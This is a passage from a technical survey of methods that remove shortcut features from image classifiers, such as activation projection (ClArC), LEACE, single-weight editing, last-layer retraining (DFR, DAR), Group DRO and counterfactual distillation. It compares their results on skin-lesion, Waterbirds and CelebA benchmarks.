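Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC after the last convolutional layer of VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They fitted the CAVs to pairs of images that differed only in an inserted artifact. For band-aids in EfficientNet-B0, these CAVs had an alignment of 0.45 with the change caused by inserting a band-aid, while CAVs fitted to ordinary images with and without band-aids had an alignment of −0.08. The comparison favors the paired images because the test inserted band-aids in the same way. Still, with an alignment near zero, the projection would remove something almost unrelated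 to the inserted band-aid.

Even the better CAVs overlapped with valid features. In ResNet18, the CAV for light reflections also gave high scores to artifact-free photographs with pale skin or white patches of skin, features that may matter for the diagnosis.

The damage was greatest in networks trained to recognize ten kinds of computer-generated birds, where ten background objects served as shortcuts for one kind. Projecting out all ten objects lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Guessing would give 10%. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity between an object's CAV and the average direction of a kind of bird reached 0.90, so removing the objects also removed much of what distinguished the birds.

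### Editing only the images that need it

P-ClArC edits the network's activations for every image, with or without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues warn that it also removes the feature for every class. For example, suppressing hurdles, a shortcut for horses, may also suppress the stripes that identify a zebra. Their reactive version, R-ClArC, first runs the image through the network as usual. If the image meets a certain condition, the network repeats the computation from the edited layer onward, with only the relevant artifacts projected out.

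The condition for applying the correction can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, a detector finds the artifact, or the artifact has high relevance. It can also be that the prediction follows a strategy already known to be invalid, or that a specialist asks for the correction. Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two conditions and their combination.

The skin lesion models were corrected for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. The table shows percent accuracy on biased images, which all have a pasted reflection, followed by accuracy on clean images in parentheses.

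| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, predicted class | R-ClArC, detector | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.1 (79.5) | 56.8 (63.8) | 47.7 (78.2) | 27.6 (79.2) | 27.4 (79.2) |
| ResNet18 | 50.1 (83.3) | 45.1 (61.0) | 59.5 (83.3) | 46.2 (83.0) | 50.3 (83.0) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 (85.3) | 51.7 (51.5) | 65.7 (78.6) | 59.8 (83.5) | 63.0 (84.4) |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell to 51.5%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here weights all eight classes equally, was 8.5%. A network that reached 51.5% accuracy by giving every image the most common label would also have an F1 score of 8.5%.

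With both conditions, R-ClArC kept clean accuracy within 1 point of the original, but it barely helped on biased images in ResNet18. The predicted class alone was the most useful condition, raising accuracy on biased images by 8 to 28 points in all three networks. The detector was less useful, although it correctly identified whether a reflection was present in over 90% of held-out images. In VGG16, accuracy on biased images was 27.6% with the detector and 56.8% when P-ClArC edited every image, so the detector probably missed many of the pasted reflections.

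The predicted class can also be the wrong condition for applying the edit. In another experiment with two kinds of birds, researchers added a green box to a third of the images of the first kind and labeled them as the second. ResNet18 represented the box and the second kind of bird in similar directions, so editing every image it assigned to the second kind made it misclassify real birds of that kind. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same as with P-ClArC. Requiring the detector to find a box before editing kept clean accuracy at 97.6% and raised accuracy on images with a box from 12.1% to 97.0%. A condition can spare images that the projection would damage, but it doesn't make the projection more effective, and in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 no version of the edit improved accuracy on images with a box.

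### Blocking the evidence for one class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoid editing the activations that all the classes share. Their method, SpuFix, changes only the score of the class that has the shortcut. That score is a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs. For class $k$, they multiply each input by its weight, which gives a list of contributions $\psi_k(x)$. They then apply principal component analysis to these lists for all training images of the class. This finds directions $v_l$, at right angles to each other, along which the images differ most. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, component $l$ adds

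$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l \cdot (\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k)\big)$$

to the score, and the score is the sum of all the $\alpha_l$ plus a constant. SpuFix removes the positive contributions of the components $S_k$ that a person has labeled as spurious:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x), 0\big).$$

Suppose the score for "hummingbird" is 11, of which 5 comes from a component for bird feeders. SpuFix lowers the score to 6. If there is no feeder and the component contributes −1, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. A feeder can still contribute to the scores of other classes. The method assumes that the shortcut forms its own principal component, separate from the bird.

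Neuhaus and colleagues searched for such components in a ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In such a network, adjusting a gray image to maximize one component produces a recognizable picture of what the component responds to. One researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

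The researchers don't need to repeat the inspection for other networks. For each spurious component, they find the direction in the other network that has the greatest covariance with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. This is the Pattern-CAV calculation with the value of $\alpha_l$ in place of a yes-or-no label.

To test the edit, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. They then measured how well the predicted probability of the class separates test images of the class from these photographs. The table shows the AUC averaged over the 100 classes, where 1 means perfect separation.

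| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score in the robust ResNet50 but only 6% in the Vision Transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet. The ResNet50 may have had an advantage, because the researchers ranked the candidate photographs by its values of $\alpha_l$, the quantity that SpuFix cuts off. However, a different robust ResNet50 improved almost as much, from 0.651 to 0.764. For the Vision Transformer, pretraining on ImageNet-21k made a much larger difference than SpuFix. Some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders and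 flags, have their own classes in that dataset.

### Erasing everything a linear classifier could detect

After LEACE is applied, no linear classifier can use the activations to predict whether the artifact is present better than a constant guess would. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when images with and without the artifact have the same mean activations. Among all edits that achieve this with a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change.

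For an artifact that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to a simple form if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations has an inverse. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all activations and $\delta$ the difference between the means with and without the artifact. Then

$$a' = a - \delta\,\frac{g \cdot (a - \mu)}{g \cdot \delta}, \qquad g = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The vector $\delta$ is the Pattern-CAV, and $g$ is the direction of a linear classifier fitted by least squares without a penalty. LEACE therefore uses $g$ to measure how much of the artifact is present and $\delta$ to subtract it.

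The earlier example shows the benefit. It had $a_1 = s + d$ and $a_2 = d$, where $s$ is the artifact and $d$ is a disturbance such as dark skin. Here $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $g$ points along $(1, -1)$. The table shows the results of both edits on four equally common images.

| Image | Before | P-ClArC with (1, 0) | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact, $d = 0$ | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Artifact, $d = 3$ | (4, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
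| No artifact, $d = 0$ | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| No artifact, $d = 3$ | (3, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| **Mean squared change** | | **2.75** | **0.25** |

Either edit makes the images with the artifact match those without it. P-ClArC does this by making the first activation constant, while LEACE preserves that activation's information about skin. Belrose and colleagues also prove that projecting out the difference between the means is enough for linear erasure, so P-ClArC has the same guarantee as LEACE when it uses an exact Pattern-CAV, but not when it uses the CAV of an SVM.

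The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. VGG16's three fully connected layers can together pick up nonlinear traces of the artifact. ResNet50 has only one linear layer after its final averaging step, so an edit there gives images with and without the artifact the same average score. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two kinds of images differently when their averages are equal. Suppose every image without the artifact scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the rest score −9. Both averages are 0, but a random image with the artifact outscores a random image without it 90% of the time.

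Like a CAV, LEACE needs to be fitted to images from a single class. In the earlier example, one activation is 1 for a patch and another is 1 for benign lesions. If LEACE is fitted to the whole ISIC dataset, it lowers the second activation to about 0.89 for benign lesions with a patch and raises it to 1.08 for those without one. The activation for benign lesions then depends on whether there was a patch. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that erases the artifact but preserves the covariance between the activations and the class label.

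Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on language models, not image classifiers. In a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, erasing gender information lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and narrowed the typical gap between success rates for women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Further training can therefore undo part of the benefit even when the erased information is no longer linearly available.

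### Rewriting what a layer does with a feature

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) describes an edit that makes the network process the feature as if it were something harmless. The method treats a layer as a memory that maps a *key*, the activations entering the layer at one position in the image, to a *value*, the activations leaving it. Using a pair of images that differ only in the feature, it changes the layer's weights so that the key from the image with the feature produces the value from the image without it. For a band-aid, the second image could be the same photograph with synthetic skin painted over the band-aid.

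For a linear layer with weights $W$, one key $k$ and the desired value $v$, the update is

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where the matrix $C$ describes how often other keys occur in each direction. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The factor $C^{-1}$ protects common keys. If $k = (1, 1)$ and other keys are, in mean square, nine times as large along the first axis as along the second, a key of (1, 0) receives only 10% of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives 90%. In a real network, Santurkar and colleagues find the update by optimization, because the layers are not linear and the feature covers many positions.

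They used the method to correct a weakness in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. CLIP mistakes a household object for an iPod when a piece of paper reading "iPod" is attached to it. The researchers took one picture with the word, covered the word with a white patch in a copy, and edited a ResNet50-based version of CLIP to treat the word as blank. This corrected every error the paper labels had caused in their small test set. Fine-tuning on the same picture also corrected many of the errors, but it made the network worse on normal iPod images or led it to associate the word with another object.

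In a larger test on VGG16 and ResNets, they changed the appearance of objects and surfaces, for example by making wheels look wooden. With three pairs of images from a single class, the edit often corrected more than 20% of the errors these changes caused in other classes. Fine-tuning helped on the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it fixed on the others.

The edit applies wherever the feature occurs, so it can harm classes that need that feature. Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16 to treat snowy roads like ordinary roads. On 246 ImageNet test images containing snow, accuracy then fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications. They warn that the same edit would be a mistake in a dataset where snow is essential to some classes.

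### Changing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change one weight in the last layer. To find it, they copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to recognize the shortcut as if it were a class. They score each of its weights by multiplying two sums over the images with the shortcut, one of the activation at the weight and one of the size of its loss gradient. A further factor favors weights whose activations are concentrated in few classes. Finally, they change the weight in the original network that corresponds to the highest-scoring one.

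The new value comes from a condition on angles. If a class score is $y = w \cdot a + b$, the vector $(w_1, \dots, w_n, -1)$ is perpendicular to the surface that this equation describes. Hakemi and colleagues change only $w_j$ and require the new vector to be at a right angle to the old one:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_i^2 + w_j w_j' + 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

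They describe this as canceling the weight's effect, but the new weight isn't zero. In the head $2a_1 + 0.5a_2$, the band-aid weight changes from 2 to −(0.25 + 1)/2 = −0.625, so band-aids now count against "benign." If the original weight were 0.1, the new one would be −12.5. Hakemi and colleagues therefore usually go only part of the way, with a rate $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = r\,w_j' + (1 - r)\,w_j.$$

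In the example, a rate of about 0.76 makes the band-aid weight zero.

They tested the edit on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the water or land behind a bird. In CelebA, it is gender, which the classifier uses to predict hair color. In the MetaShift task, it is the furniture or other objects around a cat or dog. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the edit.

| Network | Dataset | Worst group | Average |
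|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Waterbirds | 75.3 → 93.2 | 99.7 → 95.1 |
| | CelebA | 48.8 → 84.9 | 95.9 → 90.3 |
| | MetaShift | 62.1 → 78.3 | 72.9 → 78.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 89.3 → 93.6 | 96.8 → 96.2 |
| | CelebA | 94.1 → 95.4 | 97.4 → 97.1 |

These are large gains for a change to one weight per class, although ResNet50's average accuracy fell by about 5 points on two of the datasets. The Vision Transformers gained less, but they had relied less on the shortcuts before the edit.

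Hakemi and colleagues choose the weight without group labels, but they choose $r$ by watching the accuracy of the worst group, which requires such labels. Although they present the method as needing no group labels, it is therefore fairer to compare it with methods that use group labels for validation. One of these, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 72.8% on MetaShift. The single-weight edit was better on two of the three datasets.

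The edit relies on one weight encoding most of the shortcut and little else. The researchers tested this by trying to remove one digit at a time from a network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. It worked for every digit except 3, probably because a 3 shares almost all its features with an 8. In CelebA, where the features are also more entangled, they needed a rate of 65%, compared with 13% in Waterbirds.

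### When the network has nothing to fall back on

These edits can only use what the network has already learned. Delzer and Bender point out that a network can reach high accuracy through a shortcut without ever learning a valid strategy. If a head has a weight of 2 for band-aids and 0 for the lesion, removing the band-aid direction gives every picture the same score. Retraining the last layer can help if some activation still distinguishes malignant from benign lesions. Hakemi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks with shortcuts often learn such features. If no activation distinguishes the lesions, the earlier layers have to change too.

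P-ClArC can also push such a network toward one class, because it makes every image look as though the artifact were absent, and the network may associate that absence with the class. In the earlier comparison of two models, the one that relies only on the patch would classify every lesion as malignant after the edit.

The severity of this problem depends on how much the network had to rely on other evidence during training. If an artifact appears in 20% of one class, the network has to classify the other 80% some other way. But if the artifact correctly predicts the label for 98% of the images, the network needs other evidence for only the remaining 2%.

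One can check this before editing by measuring each class's accuracy on images without the artifact. The patch-only model gets none of the benign lesions right, so it needs further training. The VGG16 trained on the ISIC patches is better suited to editing without retraining, because it still recognized most benign lesions without their patches.

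## Removing the shortcut by retraining on different images

Unlike penalties and edits, which leave the training images unchanged, this approach trains the network further on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so that relying on the shortcut raises the loss. Such images are usually scarce, and the methods differ mainly in how they work with only a few or obtain more.

### Refitting only the last layer

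Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It keeps the trained feature extractor, discards the last layer and fits a new one to a small set of images whose groups are known:

1. Run the images through the network and record the inputs to the last layer, 2,048 numbers per image in ResNet50. Rescale each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
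2. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Fit a new last layer to these images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The earlier example had 1,000 lesions, with 490 images in each majority group and 10 in each minority group. DFR would keep 10 images from each of the four groups, or 40 in all. In these 40 images, the patch appears equally often beside malignant and benign lesions, so predicting the label from the patch would be right only half the time.

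Step 3 is a logistic regression. For labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1 and last-layer inputs $a(x_i)$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot a(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero, which matters because there are often more inputs than images. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the land or water behind a bird, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 images for the 2,048 inputs. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with this term and 87.7% without it.

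### What the feature extractor has already learned

DFR assumes that the network learned the core features but gave them too little weight in the last layer. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet50 on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain gray background.

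| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds once the background was removed. The score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Lowering the weights of the background features can therefore let the bird determine the label.

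These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which accounts for much of the result. With random starting weights, DFR reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. With an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, too few to learn good bird features from scratch. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, starting from random weights worked better, reaching 85.0% compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone. The network learned to recognize hair color from CelebA's biased images, even though gender was an easy substitute.

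The assumption can also fail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on the kind of images described earlier, which pair a handwritten digit, the shortcut, with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer recognized the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, accuracy was about the same as after refitting a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

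### The original results and the details behind them

The table shows percent accuracy on the worst group, with mean accuracy in parentheses. The mean is weighted by each group's share of the training data. Group DRO, the strongest established method at the time, trains the whole network to do well on its worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) |
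| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| DFR | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO while using group labels only for the validation images. Group DRO needs them for every training image as well.

The images used to refit the last layer should not come from the training set. On CelebA, refitting on training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 88.3% on held-out images. A network can partly memorize its few counterexamples, so their activations differ from those of new images of the same kind. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the counterexamples from the training set and used them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, so the counterexamples were more useful when the feature extractor had never seen them.

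Discarding majority images also works better than showing minority images more often. When the researchers kept all the CelebA validation images and sampled each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was only 67.7%. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had reported the same result in networks large enough to fit all their training images.

Retraining more layers did not help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last residual block from scratch gave 90.7%, and retraining the whole network on the small balanced set gave 35.6%.

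DFR also works on Vision Transformers, because they end in a linear layer. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layers of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs and copies whose textures had been replaced. They tested both models on images in which shape and texture matched different classes. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 30.6% in ResNet50, and from 36% to 39.9% in ViT-B/16. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.5 points in ResNet50 and rose by half a point in ViT-B/16.

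### Refitting on skin lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a ResNet50 trained on the ISIC images with colored patches. None of the malignant images had patches, so they pasted patches into 60 for refitting and 479 for testing.

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
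| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

For lesions without a patch, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on malignant lesions but fell by 17 on benign ones, so the mean of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Much of the change therefore came from the classifier labeling more lesions malignant, whether or not they were. The training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, while the refitting set had equal numbers. That difference would cause such a shift even without a shortcut.

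The last row doesn't show that the network now ignores patches either. Before the repair, pasting a patch made almost no difference to the accuracy on malignant lesions. Afterward, accuracy on these lesions was 13 points higher with a patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since every pasted patch in the refitting set was beside a malignant lesion.

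Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. DFR had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. DFR can't remove such a neuron's response to the patch without also removing its response to the lesion, because the same weight applies to both.

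One remedy is to give the new classifier more features to choose from. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network may discard core information before its last layer. They therefore select features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Relearning how to combine positions

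In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace the mixed neurons to the averaging step near the end of networks such as ResNet50. Before that step, a channel may respond to the core feature at one position and to the shortcut at another, and averaging merges the two responses into one number.

Suppose an image has two positions, and a channel responds with 4 to either a malignant lesion or a band-aid. A malignant lesion without a band-aid gives (4, 0), and a benign lesion with one gives (0, 4). Both average 2, so the last layer can't distinguish them by this channel. If the network weighted the lesion's position by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, the results would be 3.6 and 0.4.

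Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) learns such weights. If $A_{jp}$ is the activation of channel $j$ at position $p$, DAR replaces the plain average over $P$ positions with a weighted sum:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_p A_{jp} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_p \alpha_{jp}(A)\, A_{jp}.$$

A small attention module computes the weights $\alpha_{jp}$ from the activations themselves, so the weights can adjust to where the lesion is in each picture. The method first trains the network as usual, then replaces the averaging step with the attention module. Finally, it trains that module and a new last layer on a small balanced set, keeping all earlier layers frozen.

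Chew and Wang measured the mixing with images that combine a digit, the shortcut, with a photograph, the core feature. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect on the prediction before any repair, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. It accounted for 95.6% in a network trained on images where the digit was uninformative.

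The main experiments trained ResNet18 from random weights and used 1,000 balanced images for the repair. In SpuCo-Animals, the network distinguishes landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and about 95% of the animals appear against the usual background for their class. The table gives percent accuracy on all counterexamples together, which is usually higher than worst group accuracy.

| Dataset | No correction | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
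|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| Digits with photographs | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious (dogs, background) | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars (several shortcuts) | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR did better than DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4 points. When the shortcut in SpuCo-Animals was weaker, with 90% of the backgrounds matching, DAR led by 5.7 points (70.9% against 65.2%).

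Chew and Wang then tested changes to the attention module on SpuCo-Animals. Accuracy fell when they used one set of attention weights instead of several, used one attention layer instead of two, or added information about each position's location in the picture. DAR did better than a version of DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer. That version has far more weights to adjust than DAR, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain DAR's gain.

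DAR needs the shortcut and the core feature to be in different places in the image. When the researchers used the color of a digit as the shortcut, DAR did no better than DFR. A shortcut that changes the brightness of a whole X-ray should cause the same problem. DAR also can't be applied directly to ViT-B/16, which computes its label from the class token and has no final average to replace.

### Training on the worst group

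Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) for large networks. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group with 1% of the images contributes little. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives every group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts the weights gradually:

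$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}.$$

It then updates the network, multiplying each image's gradient by the weight of its group. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With $\eta = 1$, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stay the same, the next update changes the weights to 0.12 and 0.88.

Group DRO can fail because a large network can memorize its training images. The network can use the background for most of the birds and memorize the 56 waterbirds on land by details that don't help with new pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this in ResNet50, which classified nearly every training image correctly but did badly on the worst group of test images. They tried to prevent memorization in two ways, by penalizing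 large weights much more strongly and by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

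Preventing memorization made ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit every image does best on average by sacrificing accuracy on the small groups. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the loss on the worst-performing group. The two measures therefore work only when used together.

The model still generalizes less well on small groups than on large ones. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of images. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Together with the weight penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

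*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that when training gives extra weight to minority images, increasing the size of the network raises its error on the group it classifies least accurately.

Group DRO was designed for initial training, but Delzer and Bender apply it to a trained network that already relies on the shortcut. They keep the same loss and group weights. If the network has already memorized the counterexamples, the loss on them is small from the start, so retraining this way needs strong regularization or counterexamples that the network hasn't seen.

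### Generating the missing counterexamples

Reweighting can't add variety to a group of ten images, and it can do nothing for an empty one. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, make new images instead. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses *counterfactuals*, which are images changed just enough to flip the classifier's prediction. It works as follows:

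1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its own.
2. Use a generative model to make a small, realistic change to the image so that the classifier predicts the chosen class.
3. Show the original and the changed image to a *teacher*, who judges whether the true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, the classifier was wrong to change its prediction. Add the changed image to the training set with the original label.
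5. After going through all the images, retrain the classifier, and repeat the procedure with the new version.

If a network relies on band-aids, the easiest way to change its prediction for a malignant lesion to "benign" may be to paint a band-aid beside the lesion. A dermatologist acting as the teacher would see that the lesion is the same, so the image is added to the training set with the label "malignant". The ISIC archive has no images of malignant lesions with band-aids. If the edit had made the lesion itself look benign, the new prediction would have been correct. The teacher doesn't need to know in advance that band-aids are the problem.

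This is why CFKD can work with no counterexamples. When the shortcut and the core feature always occur together, it is impossible to tell from the training images which of the two determines the label. DFR has no images for the empty groups, and a CAV can't be fitted within one class because either every image of that class has the artifact or none does. CFKD gets the missing images from the generative model and uses the teacher to determine which feature should decide the label. The generative model must still be able to change one feature without the other, even if the two always occur together in its training data.

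Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with other repairs on five datasets:

- **Square.** The brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling.** A copyright tag is more opaque on photographs of smiling celebrities.
- **Blond.** Gender is a shortcut for hair color.
- **Camelyon17.** The hospital that supplied a tissue image is a shortcut for cancer.
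- **Follicles.** The classifier has to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicles in rats by their cell layers, but the later stage is usually larger. These are 1,507 real images with a naturally occurring shortcut.

For the first four, they used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between the shortcut and the label. With classes of equal size, this leaves about 20 counterexamples. The table shows average group accuracy in percent.

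| Dataset | No correction | Random changes by a generative model | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

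CFKD performed best on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC was 2.6 points better. Random changes made by the same generative model helped little, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more images. CFKD still worked on Square and Smiling when the correlation was perfect. Delzer and Bender later also found CFKD the most consistently effective of the methods they compared.

The teacher gave CFKD a considerable advantage in these experiments. In most of them, the teacher was a second network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Someone who has such data could use the second network directly. The other methods received perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues argue put CFKD at a disadvantage, but those labels contain much less information than a network that already solves the task. CFKD also improved accuracy when there was no correlation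 to remove, which suggests that some of its gains come from information the teacher provides about other features.

A human teacher also worked, though the researchers tested this only on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. In real use, a person may have to judge thousands of image pairs.

The quality of the generative method matters just as much. With three older counterfactual methods, accuracy on Camelyon17 was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the repair. Some of these methods favor changes to only a few pixels, so they can miss a shortcut that fills the background.

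CFKD also uses *feedback accuracy*, rather than validation accuracy, to decide when to stop. This is the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. The counterfactuals for "smiling" altered the copyright tag before the repair and the facial expression afterward.

### Forgetting the biased images

Methods for forgetting particular images usually serve privacy. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use them against shortcuts by choosing the images that contain the shortcut as the ones to forget. Two of their methods minimize

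$$\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{retain}}) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forget}}),$$

which keeps the loss low on the images to retain and drives it up on the images to forget. *Gradient ascent* adjusts the network's existing weights. *Low-rank fine-tuning* (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds a product $AB$ of two thin matrices. For a 512 by 512 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. *Teacher-student forgetting* uses a second network trained only on the retained images. It pulls the repaired network's predictions toward the teacher's on those images and pushes them away from the teacher's on the images to forget.

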